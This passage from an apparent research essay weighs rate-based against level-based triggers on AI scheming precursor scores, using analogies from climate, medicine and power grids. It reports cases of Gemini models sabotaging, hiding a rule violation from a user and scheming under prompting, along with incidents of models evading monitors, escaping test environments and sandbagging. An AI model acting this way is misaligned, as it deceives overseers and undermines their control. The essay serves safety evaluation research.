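That doesn't help if the two models interpret the same test differently. Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied how Gemini behaves when its reasoning shows that it considers a scenario artificial. Gemini acted unethically less often than usual when it took the scenario for a trap or a safety test, and more often when it took it for a puzzle or a simulation without consequences. The team had no direct evidence that the interpretation caused the behaviour, but if it does, a change in interpretation can look like a change in propensity. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the runs that it takes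 for puzzles and in none of the others. If the share of runs taken for puzzles grows from 20% to 50% in the next generation, measured misbehaviour rises from 2% to 5%, even though the new model responds to each kind of situation exactly as the old one did.

Uneven gaps between releases distort a rate of change measured per generation. Converting to a rate per year magnifies the error when the gap is short, so a standard error of 6.5 points on a three-month jump becomes 26 points per year.

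Tests also lose sensitivity when nearly all attempts fail or nearly all succeed. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, relate scores to capability with an S-shaped curve, as in item response theory. On a standard curve of this kind, gaining one unit of capability raises a score from 1.8% to 4.7% near the bottom and from 38% to 62% in the middle. Steady improvement in capability therefore appears to speed up as scores rise from near 0% and to slow down as they approach 100%. Adding easier or harder tasks will correct this, but adding more tasks of the same difficulty won't.

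### More scheming-related reasoning in Gemini 3

Google DeepMind's propensity tests show how hard it can be to interpret a rise. In *Gram*, Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) put Gemini models into 17 simulated jobs that gave them an incentive for sabotage. Another AI system simulated the environment and, in the main condition, did not push the models towards misbehaviour. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs, and in up to 8% when the other system tried to provoke them. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that scheming-related reasoning increased notably from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 but gives no figures for the increase, so nobody outside the company can compare it with the rate that would set off a trigger.

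Rates this low are hard to compare in any case. Distinguishing a 2% rate from a 3% rate with 80% reliability takes about 3,800 independent runs per model, and repeated runs of the same 17 scenarios are not independent.

If the increase is real, it has at least three possible explanations. Newer models may be better at spotting opportunities to scheme, less well aligned, or more willing to play along with a scenario that looks fictional. One of the researchers suspected a mix of all three. Unpublished evidence indicated that greater ability was not the whole explanation, but the researcher had no good evidence of how much each factor contributed. The researcher also wasn't sure how different being willing to play a misaligned role is from being close to misaligned.

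There is decent evidence that the artificial setting matters. Lindner and colleagues found that sabotage fell close to zero in more realistic scenarios without nudges. In the companion study, Gemini models worked on Google DeepMind's real safety code, where they could have weakened the systems that monitor models like them. None schemed without special prompting. When the researchers added prompts that encouraged situational awareness or pursuit of goals but didn't give the models a hidden goal, only Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview schemed, and only with two of the ten prompts. It also needed less nudging than Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview and role-played more readily.

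Role-play can't easily explain everything, though. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent built from an official Google tutorial. After one of its tools returned an unexpected response, the model broke an explicit rule that it had recognised in its reasoning, and hid the violation from the user. Nobody had attacked or provoked it. This is one case with no comparison to Gemini 2.5, so it is evidence about Gemini 3's behaviour but not about the increase.

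Some apparent scheming is error. In *SysAdmin* (2026), an AI judge flagged Gemini models for seeking power more often than other models, but the paper attributes some of this behaviour to hallucination or a failure of ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, would finish its assigned task and then start on the next one in a visible queue without being asked. If newer models make fewer such mistakes, a judge will raise fewer false flags, which could hide a real increase in scheming.

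A rate trigger on scheming-related reasoning would have responded the same way to all of these causes. An increase due to role-play calls mainly for better tests, while one due to worse alignment calls for caution with the model.

### Watching many scores at once

A developer that sets a rate trigger on every precursor score will get more false alarms than each trigger would give alone. With a bar of 13 points, a score that has not really changed has a 2.5% chance of rising past it by luck. For sixteen independent scores, the number of stealth and situational awareness tests in Google DeepMind's full set, the chance that at least one does so is

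1 − 0.975¹⁶ ≈ 33%

Over four generations, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 80%. To bring the chance for one generation down to 2.5%, the developer would have to raise the threshold on every score from 13 points to about 19, and would then miss more real rises. Errors that the scores share make the problem somewhat smaller.

Choosing which score to worry about after seeing the results has a similar effect. Järviniemi and colleagues take explicit measures against circular analysis, in which researchers use the same data to pick out an effect and estimate its size. The largest of sixteen jumps is probably partly due to chance, so its measured size is likely too high. The remedy is to rerun that test on fresh tasks and use only the new result.

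For the same reason, an extreme jump tends to be followed by a smaller one (regression to the mean). The effect is especially strong for jumps because two successive jumps share a score. If luck adds 6 points to generation 4's score, the jump from generation 3 is 6 points too large and the jump to generation 5 is 6 points too small. Suppose true growth is a steady 5 points per generation and the developer measures a jump of 17. On average, half of the extra 12 points comes from good luck in the newer score, so the best forecast for the next jump is 5 − 6 = −1 points.

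A developer that tightened its safeguards or changed its training after the jump of 17 might conclude from the next result that the change had worked.

Luck could partly explain why Claude Opus 4.7 scored close to Anthropic's old trend line after Claude Mythos Preview had scored far above it. But later Mythos models also stayed above the line, and one model's lucky score would not cause that.

### Counts of incidents

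Reports of AI systems misbehaving rose sharply in 2026, but the number of reports may not be a good precursor score. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases by late September, including attempts to get around monitors and escape from test environments. Most had caused no known harm in the real world.

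Random error hardly matters in a count this large. A count of 10,000 has a standard error of about 100, or 1%, if the incidents are independent. The difficulty is that the number depends on much more than the models' behaviour:

incidents found = runs × rate of misbehaviour × share noticed

If a company increases its runs from 200,000 to 400,000 and the share of incidents it notices from a quarter to half, the number of incidents it counts rises from 1,000 to 4,000 even though the rate of misbehaviour stays at 2%.

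Both of the other factors probably grew in 2026. Mills points out that companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate produces tens of thousands of incidents. In some of those runs, testers were trying to make the model misbehave. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one kind of adversarial test, but it could not complete the task any other way.

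Scrutiny also increased. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a procedure that OpenAI introduced in September. Any employee can flag a suspected case for review, and the company publishes straightforward cases within six business days. The earliest of the six incidents dated from the previous October. A chart by date of disclosure would show all six as a burst in September, although they happened over many months.

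The models' behaviour may still have changed. OpenAI, which paused training of its most capable models later that month, blamed both weak security controls and abilities that had grown faster than it expected. To separate the two, a company would need to count incidents per thousand runs of the same kind, using the same monitoring. It could apply its current monitoring to stored records from older models, which is equivalent to giving two models the same tasks.

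### How soon a real acceleration would show

Ho and colleagues, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, tested how quickly an analyst could detect an acceleration in general AI progress. Their statistical model, which also underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, draws on 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. For the test, they generated artificial data, so they knew the true rate of progress. In a typical set-up, 600 models appeared over ten years, each model had results on a quarter of 30 benchmarks, and the rate of progress doubled at the start of 2027.

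The detector calculated a slope ratio for the leading models, as Anthropic does, but estimated the breakpoint from the data. It reported an acceleration if the ratio exceeded a threshold. When noise was moderate and all models were speeding up, it detected the doubling within two to three months.

Noise affected detection time the most. Increasing it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter did. Whether progress sped up twofold, fourfold or eightfold made little difference.

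The detector was fast partly because it gave many false alarms. On artificial data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, with a range from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. If real accelerations occur in one period out of ten and the detector catches them all, then at that average rate only about 23% of its alarms are real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it alongside other evidence to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. That seems right, and it implies that an alarm should trigger modest responses, such as another round of tests.

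On real data, the detector placed a change of pace around April 2024, shortly before reasoning models appeared. Progress went from 0.352 to 0.689 units per year, a ratio of about 1.95, just below the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues had set. A few more scores could have changed whether the ratio met the threshold.

A developer watching for scheming would have far less data. Ho and colleagues simulated about 60 models per year, while one developer might release three generations in that time. Two to three months is therefore best read as a lower limit on the detection delay for a precursor score, and any delay shortens the lead time.

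### Level triggers are noisy too

Defenders of rate triggers can reply that a level trigger also relies on an uncertain score, and that it errs most often when the true score is near the trigger level, where the decision matters. On 100 tasks with a trigger level of 40%, a model with a true score of 30% sets off the trigger by luck only about 1.5% of the time, but a model with a true score of 38% does so 34% of the time. At a true score of 42%, the trigger fails to fire 34% of the time. Repeated testing makes an early alarm more likely. If a developer tests five snapshots that all have a true score of 38%, the chance that at least one reaches 40% is 87%.

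Random error affects level triggers too, but it does less damage. When it makes a level trigger fire too early, the true score is usually close to the trigger level, so the developer responds a little sooner than planned. A rate trigger can fire when the true score has not changed. It is also exposed to error in every generation, whereas a level trigger is exposed mainly in the one or two generations when a steadily rising score is near the trigger level.

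A developer can also allow for random error in a level trigger by enlarging the safety buffer. If the trigger is set at 32% instead of 40%, it has about a 95% chance of firing on a model whose true score is 40%. The drawback is that the response starts one or two generations earlier if scores grow by 5 points per generation.

This kind of calculation isn't possible for a bias of unknown size, such as deliberate underperformance. Such a bias affects rate triggers less than level triggers if it stays constant from one model to the next, but not if models get better at underperforming as their situational awareness grows.

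## Choosing a trigger when the dangerous score is unknown

A safety buffer makes sense only if the developer knows roughly where the danger level T is. Apollo Research's July 2025 back-test is the most direct evidence on how well precursor scores can locate T, and its results are discouraging.

### Apollo's back-test

Apollo used its precursor tests from May 2024, which include the garbled email and gender reveal party tasks, to assess GPT-4o. In December 2024, it released direct tests for scheming. These give a model a goal, let it discover that its developers or users want something else, and record whether it deceives or subverts them. Apollo could then check whether a threshold on the earlier tests would have given warning of high scores on the later ones.

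Apollo ran each of 22 models 100 times on every test. Each test had an easy, a medium and a hard version, with fewer hints as the difficulty rose. In the easy version of the email task, for example, the prompt explained that a filter was garbling the output and named the file with the blocked words, while the hard version gave no hint.

For each difficulty, Apollo tried a 10 × 10 grid of threshold pairs, with one threshold for the precursor score and one for the scheming score. It was looking for a rule such as "no model that averages below 0.3 on the precursors scores above 0.1 on scheming", and it counted each model that broke the rule as a miss. Some pairs had few misses, but often only because the rule was almost trivially true. With thresholds of 0.32 for precursors and 0.85 for scheming, for example, only a model that schemed in more than 85% of runs could break the rule. Many of the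 more useful pairs, in which the precursor threshold was at least as high as the scheming threshold, produced misses, and Apollo judged the error rates unacceptable for high-risk decisions.

Apollo also tried to predict scheming scores from precursor scores with a straight line, but the fit was poor. The easy precursor tests were somewhat useful, while the hard ones were neutral or misleading. Apollo's explanation is that the hard versions often depend on one unexpected insight. In the email task, models have to suspect a filter, which is very unusual in normal use, so even very capable models often scored 0. On such a test, a level trigger doesn't fire and a rate trigger has no rise to measure until some model has the insight and the score jumps.

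Precursor scores correlated strongly with general ability (r = 0.82). The correlation for scheming scores was weaker (r = 0.41) and not statistically significant. The precursor tests may therefore have measured a model's general ability more than how close it is to scheming.

Apollo describes the work as a research note, less rigorous than a paper. It cautions that the set of tests was small and that other precursor tests might do better. It also notes that the scheming tests mix ability with propensity, which may explain part of the poor fit. Apollo recommends testing for the dangerous ability directly wherever possible.

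The back-test covered only fixed thresholds, but it gives little support to rate triggers. If a precursor score is a poor guide to scheming, a rise in that score probably is too. The back-test also measured only how well precursor scores predicted scores on another test. The score at which scheming could cause serious harm is less directly connected to the precursor, and nobody has observed it.

### The risk of one more step

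A developer who doesn't know T can still spread probability over the places where it might be. Let F(t) be the probability that T is at or below t. Suppose that the current score is x, that the next generation will raise it by Δ points, and that people would notice if a model crossed T. Since nobody has noticed a crossing, T must be above x, and the chance that the next step crosses it is

[F(x + Δ) − F(x)] / [1 − F(x)]

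The numerator is the probability that T lies between the old and new scores, and the denominator is the probability that T lies above the old score, which is the only possibility left.

If T is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the formula reduces to Δ / (100 − x). From a score of 30, a 5-point step has a 7% chance of crossing T, and a 20-point step has a 29% chance. From a score of 70, the chances are 17% and 67%. A larger step is riskier from any starting score, and the same step is more than twice as risky from 70 as from 30, because T must lie within the remaining 30 points rather than the remaining 70.

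The formula comes from environmental economics, so applying it to scheming scores is an extrapolation, and the percentages are only illustrations. In *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, Lemoine and Traeger (2012) apply the uniform version to a temperature threshold at which the climate system would change irreversibly. In their main case, the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between the highest temperature so far and 4.27°C of warming. A further rise of 0.1°C then has a 3% chance of crossing the threshold if warming is already 1°C, and an 8% chance if it is 3°C. In their simulations, the risk of tipping raises the optimal near-term carbon tax by up to 45%. In the published version, *Watch Your Step* (2014), they report that this effect grows over time.

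An earlier model shows how level and speed combine. Tsur and Zemel (1994), in *Uncertainty and Irreversibility in Groundwater Resource Management*, consider an aquifer that seawater will ruin if the water falls below some unknown level. The risk at any moment is a term that depends on the water level, multiplied by the speed at which the water is falling. For a rising test score with density f, the same reasoning gives

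risk per generation ≈ r × f(x) / (1 − F(x))

where r is the growth per generation. With a uniform T, each point of growth adds a risk of 1.4% at a score of 30 and 3.3% at a score of 70. A trigger that uses only the score ignores one factor in this product, and a trigger that uses only the speed ignores the other.

### When only the level or only the step matters

How much each factor matters depends on the shape of F. The table gives the chance of crossing T under four beliefs about where T lies.

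| Belief about T | 30 to 35 | 30 to 50 | 70 to 75 | 70 to 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 73 and 77 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Anywhere from 0 to 100 | 7% | 29% | 17% | 67% |
| Even odds that there is no danger level, otherwise anywhere from 0 to 100 | 3% | 12% | 4% | 15% |
| Exponential with a mean of 50 | 10% | 33% | 10% | 33% |

In the first row, the developer knows T closely. Only the level a model reaches matters, so a level trigger set far enough below 73 is sufficient. A sudden jump from 30 to 50 is harmless, but a small step up from 70 may be disastrous. Tsur and Zemel, in *Resource Exploitation, Biodiversity and Ecological Events*, find the same for natural resources. If managers know the critical level, they never let the stock fall to it, and the size of the penalty for crossing it doesn't affect the best plan.

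The last row is the opposite extreme. If T has an exponential distribution with rate λ, the chance of crossing is

1 − exp(−λΔ)

and the current score x drops out. With λ at 0.02, the developer starts out expecting T to be 50 points away. After a safe climb to 70, it still expects T to be another 50 points away. Only the size of the next step matters, which is the ideal case for a rate trigger. The belief is an odd one, however, and it can't hold exactly for a test score that stops at 100.

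The third row is more realistic for a precursor that may be unrelated to scheming. Lemoine and Traeger allow for this kind of possibility by leaving some probability on levels that the climate will never reach. Doubt about whether a danger level exists lowers the estimated risk of every step and makes the starting level less important. A 20-point step is 2.3 times as risky from 70 as from 30 in the second row, but only 1.3 times as risky in the third.

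The formula also suggests an answer to the question of which scale a rate trigger should use. A developer can convert each score x into

H(x) = −ln(1 − F(x))

and equal rises in H then carry equal risk. If T is uniform, a rise of 20 points from 30 is as risky as a rise of 8.6 points from 70, so a rate trigger in ordinary points is too lenient at high scores. The answer isn't very practical, since a developer who could write down H would already know F and could calculate the risk directly.

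### What slowing down achieves

A rate trigger may seem to imply that a slow climb is safer than a fast one. If the score goes from 30 to 50 in a single step and T is uniform, the chance of crossing T is 29%. If it gets there in four steps of 5 points, the chance of crossing somewhere along the way is

1 − (65/70 × 60/65 × 55/60 × 50/55) = 29%

A slow climb in the score spreads the same risk over more model generations. It is safer only if someone uses the extra time to stop when a warning appears or to make the later steps less dangerous.

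Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies this distinction to loss of control over AI. Gan separates state hazard, the danger of operating a model of a given capability for another month, from step hazard, the danger of advancing to a stronger model:

hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard per unit of capability × speed) × e^(−safety knowledge)

If safety knowledge stays the same, the total step hazard depends only on how far the score rises. Slowing down then leaves the step hazard unchanged and adds months of state hazard.

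Gan illustrates the model with a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgments about risk, not on measurements. At full speed, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. In one alternative, the developer spends a year on safety research alone and then follows the same path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can match the original pace with an eighth of it and put the rest into safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, even if safety research is only 0.69 times as productive as the scenario's central assumption. A rate trigger would give the same reading on both paths, because the models improve equally fast. The risk is lower because of the added safety research, which is a reason to judge a trigger by the response it starts.

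Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, likewise conclude that bringing risky experiments forward leaves the total risk unchanged. But they add, in a passage that 2PM (2026) quotes, that total risk rises if the danger per month grows more than proportionally with speed. For example, if doubling the speed makes each month four times as dangerous, half as many months carry twice the total risk. This could well be true of AI development, because faster releases leave less time to test each model and make each test result out of date sooner.

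Waiting can also reveal dangers that were already there. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) analyse a regulator and a company with different interests, both of which can learn about a technology by scaling it up and by letting time pass. In their model, scaling up is irreversible, while waiting delays the benefits. They prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company learns and across a wide range of company preferences. With a finite set of technology levels, it is also the only rule with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

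This is the strongest theoretical support for regulating speed, but it doesn't favour a fixed rate such as 20 points per generation. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the regulator caps the technology's level in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. In practice, this would work much like a level trigger with a moving threshold.

### When nobody notices the crossing

The step-risk formula applies only if people notice when the dangerous score is crossed. Well owners can taste salt water, but scheming is covert by definition, and evaluation awareness can distort the tests meant to expose it, as *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) points out.

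If a crossing would leave no trace, an uneventful past is no evidence that T lies ahead. The chance that a model has already crossed T is then simply

F(x)

If the dangerous score T is uniformly distributed from 0 to 100, the probability that a model has reached it is 30% at a score of 30 and 70% at a score of 70. The probability is the same whether the score took two generations or fourteen to get there.

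Not knowing the dangerous score, T, seriously weakens the case for using a rate trigger alone. A rate trigger set at 10 points never fires on a steady climb of 5 points per generation, although the chance that a model has crossed T reaches 70% at a score of 70 and 90% at 90. If the score jumps to 70 and stays there, the trigger fires only once, while the chance that the model has crossed T remains 70%. The forum post *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* argues that, with abilities such as persuasion, a model that improves gradually may still go quickly from sometimes succeeding at something dangerous to doing it reliably.

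Stopping development doesn't remove the danger either. In Tsur and Zemel's aquifer model, the risk ends as soon as the water stops falling, because every level reached has proved safe. But a developer that freezes its models at a score of 70 may be running a model that is past T, with a new opportunity for harm every month. Gan's model includes this risk as state hazard, which continues during a pause.

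In practice, some crossings would come to light. If a crossing would have been noticed by now with probability d, the chance that one has happened unnoticed is

F(x)(1 − d) / (1 − d·F(x))

At a score of 70, this gives 54% when d is 50% and 19% when d is 90%. A record with no detected scheming is therefore reassuring only as far as the developer could have caught a schemer. Better detection also strengthens the case for a rate trigger, because it brings the developer closer to a situation where all the risk comes from the next step.

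### Why fast growth makes a quiet record less reassuring

Speed matters again if a crossing is usually detected only after a delay. Liski and Salanié (2020), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, study a catastrophe that becomes inevitable when a stock such as greenhouse gas passes an unknown threshold, but that strikes only after a random delay. A long period without a catastrophe after a slow rise suggests that the current level is safe, whereas after a fast rise the catastrophe may already be inevitable.

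For scheming, the delayed event could be the first incident that exposes a model. Suppose that a score has climbed steadily from 0 at r points per generation, and that hidden crossings come to light at a constant rate α. The chance that a model has already crossed T, given that nothing has come to light, is

A / (A + 1 − F(x)), where A = ∫ f(s) e^(−α(x − s)/r) ds, with the integral running from 0 to x

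A is the probability that the score passed T at some earlier point s and nobody has found out since. The table assumes a uniform distribution for T and an average delay of two generations, so α is 0.5.

| Current score | Growth of 5 per generation | Growth of 20 per generation | Crossings never come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12% | 23% | 30% |
| 70 | 25% | 52% | 70% |

At either score, the faster climb roughly doubles the chance that a model has already crossed T, because the slower climb left more time for any problem to appear. A rate trigger therefore detects when the developer has little experience with models at the current level, which a level trigger misses. But a model that scores 70 after a slow climb is still slightly more likely to have crossed T than one that scores 30 after a fast climb, so speed can't replace the level as a trigger.

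Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, reach a similar conclusion for a threshold that, once crossed, raises the rate of catastrophe without anyone noticing. They compare two histories in which the stock ends at the same level. Survival is good evidence that the threshold lies ahead if the stock rose early and then stayed almost constant, but it is almost uninformative if the stock rose sharply just before the decision.

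In Liski and Salanié's model, the best plan after a fast rise is to cut back at first and then expand again as time passes without a disaster, provided the damage is large enough and depends on the level when disaster strikes. They compare this to a skater on thin ice, who can still head for the shore after the first crack. The equivalent for a developer would be to withdraw a new model from its most sensitive tasks after a steep rise in its precursor scores, then return it to them gradually. Tankov (2025) studies climate policy when the threshold is unknown and measurements of whether it has been crossed are noisy. The best policy alternates between strong and weak periods as the perceived risk changes, so a developer that follows similar logic should expect to tighten and relax its precautions more than once.

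### From an acceptable risk to a trigger level

A level trigger doesn't need a known danger level. If a developer will accept a probability p that a model has secretly crossed T, it can set the trigger level L where

F(L) = p

If T is uniformly distributed and p is 30%, L is 30. The lead-time rule still applies, with this cautious guess in place of a known T. If a response takes one generation, L drops to 25 when the score grows by 5 points per generation and to 10 when it grows by 20.

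Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest something similar for AI risks in general. They recommend that a company first state how much risk is acceptable, use that to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. They don't want decisions to depend directly on risk estimates, because they consider current estimates highly unreliable.

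Koessler and colleagues cite strict standards from other industries. American aviation has a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and a British nuclear rule treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as unacceptable. If a developer set p at 1 in 10,000 and T were uniform on a scale of 100, L would be 0.01, and practically every model would set off the trigger. The comparison is too harsh in one respect, since F(x) is the chance that scheming could cause serious harm, not the chance that it will. A developer can multiply F(x) by the chance that a model would scheme, as in Balesni and colleagues' product, but only if it has a defensible estimate of that chance.

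The choice of F matters even more. Suppose one expert thinks T could be anywhere from 0 to 100, while another is sure it lies between 50 and 100. With p at 10%, the first would set L at 10 and the second at 55. No data can settle the disagreement if crossings stay hidden.

The same example gives some support to rate triggers. At a score of 70, both experts agree that a step of 5 points has a 17% chance of crossing T, provided that people would have noticed an earlier crossing. They disagreed only about levels that have since proved safe, which the step-risk formula ignores. If crossings stay hidden, they still disagree, because the first expert puts the chance that a model has already crossed T at 70% and the second puts it at 40%.

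Lemoine and Traeger consider a policymaker who is especially averse to probabilities that nobody knows with confidence. In theory, this aversion can make the policymaker either more or less cautious. In their climate simulations, it slightly increases the best carbon tax.

The Carnegie Endowment (2024) proposed candidate tripwires but deliberately drew no firm conclusions about where they should go, and said that further analysis might rule out any of the candidates. It also argued that companies should commit to precautions before there is consensus, since they were building larger systems without waiting for it. The same reasoning supports setting a provisional L from a rough F and publishing the guess so that others can challenge it.

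### Where the comparison with tipping points fails

Precursor scores are less reliable than measurements of groundwater or temperature, because a model may recognise the test and deliberately underperform. Apollo's back-test also suggests that the scores are only loosely related to scheming.

An aquifer also stays the same system as its water level falls, so a level that was safe last year is still safe. But each generation of AI models is a new system, often trained differently, so even if a model that scored 60 never schemed, its successor might scheme at the same score. Past safety is therefore weaker evidence than the step-risk formula assumes, even when developers can reliably detect scheming.

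In *Resource Management Under Catastrophic Threats* (2021), Tsur and Zemel classify environmental catastrophes partly by the uncertain conditions that trigger them. They distinguish events that occur as soon as a stock passes an unknown level from events that outside conditions, such as disease or fire, can set off at any time. Staying at the current level completely prevents the first kind, but managers can only reduce the risk of the second. Scheming combines the two, since a model may need to pass some level of ability before it can do serious harm, and may then still need an opportunity.

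Guillouet and Martimort's model also assumes that nothing people do after passing the threshold affects the chance of catastrophe, so as they become almost certain they have passed it, their best plan moves back towards ignoring the danger. That would be bad advice for a developer, who can still monitor a scheming model, restrict its access or shut it down.

Finally, a company's own decisions affect T, the danger level for scheming, whereas people don't choose the temperature at which an ice sheet collapses. Better monitoring raises T, so a research programme that starts early enough can make a dangerous score safe. A company can also lower T without training anything new, by giving an existing model access to more sensitive systems. Neither a level trigger nor a rate trigger on the precursor score would fire in that case, because the score hasn't changed.

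## What medicine and power grids found when they compared rates with levels

Nobody can yet count a scheming trigger's false alarms and misses, because no developer has a record of which models went on to scheme harmfully. Doctors and electrical engineers have used both rate and level triggers for years and know the outcomes. A biopsy shows whether a man had cancer, hospital records show which patients collapsed, and investigators can reconstruct a power cut almost second by second.

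### A rising blood marker

Prostate-specific antigen, or PSA, is a protein in the blood whose level tends to be higher in men with prostate cancer. PSA velocity is how fast that level rises. By 2011, two American guidelines recommended a biopsy for men with a high velocity, even if their PSA was still low and a physical examination found nothing. The National Cancer Institute's *PSA Velocity Does Not Improve Prostate Cancer Detection* gives the threshold as 0.35 nanograms per millilitre per year. As with scheming, the appeal is that a fast rise from a low level might reveal a danger early.

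Vickers, Till and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of guidelines on prostate-specific antigen velocity*, tested the rule on 5,519 men from the control arm of a cancer prevention trial. According to Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Change in PSA Level Does Not Predict Prostate Cancer*, the trial measured PSA every year for seven years and then offered every man a biopsy. In ordinary practice, doctors mostly biopsy men with suspicious results, so they seldom learn which of the others have cancer.

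Vickers and colleagues predicted cancer from age, PSA level, physical examination, family history and earlier biopsies, and then added PSA velocity, the rate at which PSA changes. The area under the curve (AUC) rose from 0.702 to 0.709. The AUC is the chance that a method assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen man with cancer than to a randomly chosen man without it, so guessing would score 0.5. In 1,000 such pairs, adding velocity would rank about seven more correctly. Velocity helped even less in predicting aggressive cancers.

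A biopsy rule based on PSA velocity alone would have led to many biopsies, with close to one in seven men having one. Vickers and colleagues compared it with a cut-off on the PSA level that spared about as many men without cancer from biopsy, and found that the cut-off detected more cancers of every kind.

| Type of cancer | Caught by velocity | Caught by level |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 19% | 23% |
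| Clinically significant | 22% | 32% |
| High-grade | 25% | 41% |

Other ways of calculating PSA velocity gave similar results, and Vickers and colleagues concluded that velocity did not belong in the guidelines. At a similar rate of false alarms, the PSA level was better. An AI developer who wants earlier warning can also choose between adding a rate trigger and lowering a level trigger.

One reason is that velocity largely repeats the information in the level. The review *Biomarkers for prostate cancer* describes a study of 4,907 screened men in which PSA velocity and PSA level had a correlation of 0.93, and velocity did not significantly improve predictions of who would develop cancer. A high correlation would be expected if PSA grows by a similar percentage each year in most men, because the yearly rise would then be roughly proportional to the level.

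The same can happen with precursor scores. If a score grows by 50% per generation, each jump is a third of the new score. A rate trigger set at 10 points then fires whenever the score exceeds 30, so it is equivalent to a level trigger. The rate trigger adds information only if the percentage growth varies and that variation is related to the danger.

Some medical evidence supports velocity. Loeb and colleagues (2012), in *Prostate-specific antigen velocity (PSAV) risk count improves the specificity of screening*, calculated two successive velocities for each of 18,214 men and found that men with two fast rises in a row had a higher risk of cancer. However, they counted cancers diagnosed in a screening programme, whereas Vickers and colleagues had biopsies from men with no suspicious results. *Optimizing Prostate Biopsy Pathways* (2026) also describes doctors using velocity as a supporting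 measure, along with PSA density, when a scan is inconclusive.

### Vital signs on hospital wards

Trends did better on hospital wards. Most early warning scores for patients use only current vital signs, such as heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure, which makes them level triggers. In *The value of vital sign trends for detecting clinical deterioration* (2016), Churpek, Adhikari and Edelson examined whether earlier readings would help. They used records of 269,999 admissions to five hospitals over five years, including 16,452 that ended in cardiac arrest, transfer to intensive care or death. They built their models on 60% of the data and tested them on the other 40%.

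Current values alone gave an AUC of 0.74, and adding trends raised it to 0.78. In 100 pairs of one patient who deteriorated and one who did not, trends would put about four more in the right order. The gain depended heavily on how Churpek and colleagues measured the trend:

| Addition to the current value | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|
| Slope over the readings | +0.013 |
| Lowest reading | +0.012 |
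| Change since the previous reading | −0.002 |

Adding the change since the previous reading made predictions slightly worse. That change corresponds to the simplest rate trigger for AI, the jump between two generations. Extra information can worsen predictions if a model learns chance patterns from one set of patients that don't recur in the next. Noise may also have contributed, since the difference between two readings is noisy and a slope partly averages the noise out. The lowest reading helped almost as much as the slope, but it is a level rather than a rate, so part of the benefit of "trends" came from remembering past levels.

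Trends improved predictions most for systolic blood pressure, where the AUC rose by 0.05. A likely reason is that normal blood pressure differs between people. A reading of 110 may be healthy for one patient and a steep drop for another, and a clinician needs earlier readings to tell which.

These gains are modest. Brekke and colleagues (2019) found only two eligible studies for their systematic review, *The value of vital sign trends in predicting and monitoring clinical deterioration*. They considered the improvements in Churpek and colleagues' study minor, and the differences in the other were not statistically significant.

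Measuring more often gives a better slope only if the extra readings are not mostly noise. According to *Comparing Continuous with Periodic Vital Sign Scoring for Clinical Deterioration*, most scoring protocols check a patient only once every eight hours, so staff can miss the start of a decline. But *Association of Continuously Measured Vital Signs With Respiratory Insufficiency* (2022), a study of COVID-19 patients, found the slope of continuous readings less informative than their average. It suggests that dense readings vary more, partly because they pick up a patient's activity.

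### Relays that respond to speed

The British electricity grid runs at a frequency of about 50 hertz (Hz), which falls when demand exceeds generation. Many small generators have relays, or automatic switches, that disconnect them if the frequency changes too fast. The relays are meant to detect an "island", a section of the local network that a fault has cut off from the rest. An island's supply and demand rarely match, so its frequency usually changes quickly. A generator that keeps an island running can endanger people and equipment.

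The most sensitive relays acted at 0.125 Hz per second. At that rate, the frequency takes four seconds to fall from 50 Hz to 49.5 Hz, the bottom of its normal range. Relays sometimes have to act sooner. *Frequency Changes during Large Disturbances and their Impact on the Total System* (2014), a report by Britain's network companies, explains that some networks reconnect an isolated section after as little as one second, which can badly damage a generator that is out of step. This is a strong case for a rate trigger, because a level trigger set within the normal range would fire constantly and one set outside it could fire too late.

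But the frequency also falls fast across the whole country when a large power station fails, and small generators then need to stay connected. The initial speed is roughly

rate = 50 × power lost / (2 × inertia)

where inertia is the energy stored in large spinning machines. NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025), from the operator of Britain's grid, gives figures that fit the formula. With 90 gigavolt-ampere seconds (GVA.s) of inertia, a loss of 1,800 megawatts (MW) makes the frequency fall by 0.5 Hz per second. Wind farms and international cables have replaced much of the spinning machinery, so the same loss now causes a faster fall.

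The relay setting therefore became less suitable even though nobody had changed it. In 2014 the network companies predicted rates of 0.13 to 0.57 Hz per second for large losses up to 2020, all above the most sensitive setting. The grid operator was already spending an estimated £10–15 million a year to keep the rate below 0.125 Hz per second. Measured rates also varied by location, from 0.116 to 0.168 Hz per second after a 1,000 MW loss in September 2012, so whether a relay tripped could depend on where it was.

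### The power cut of 9 August 2019

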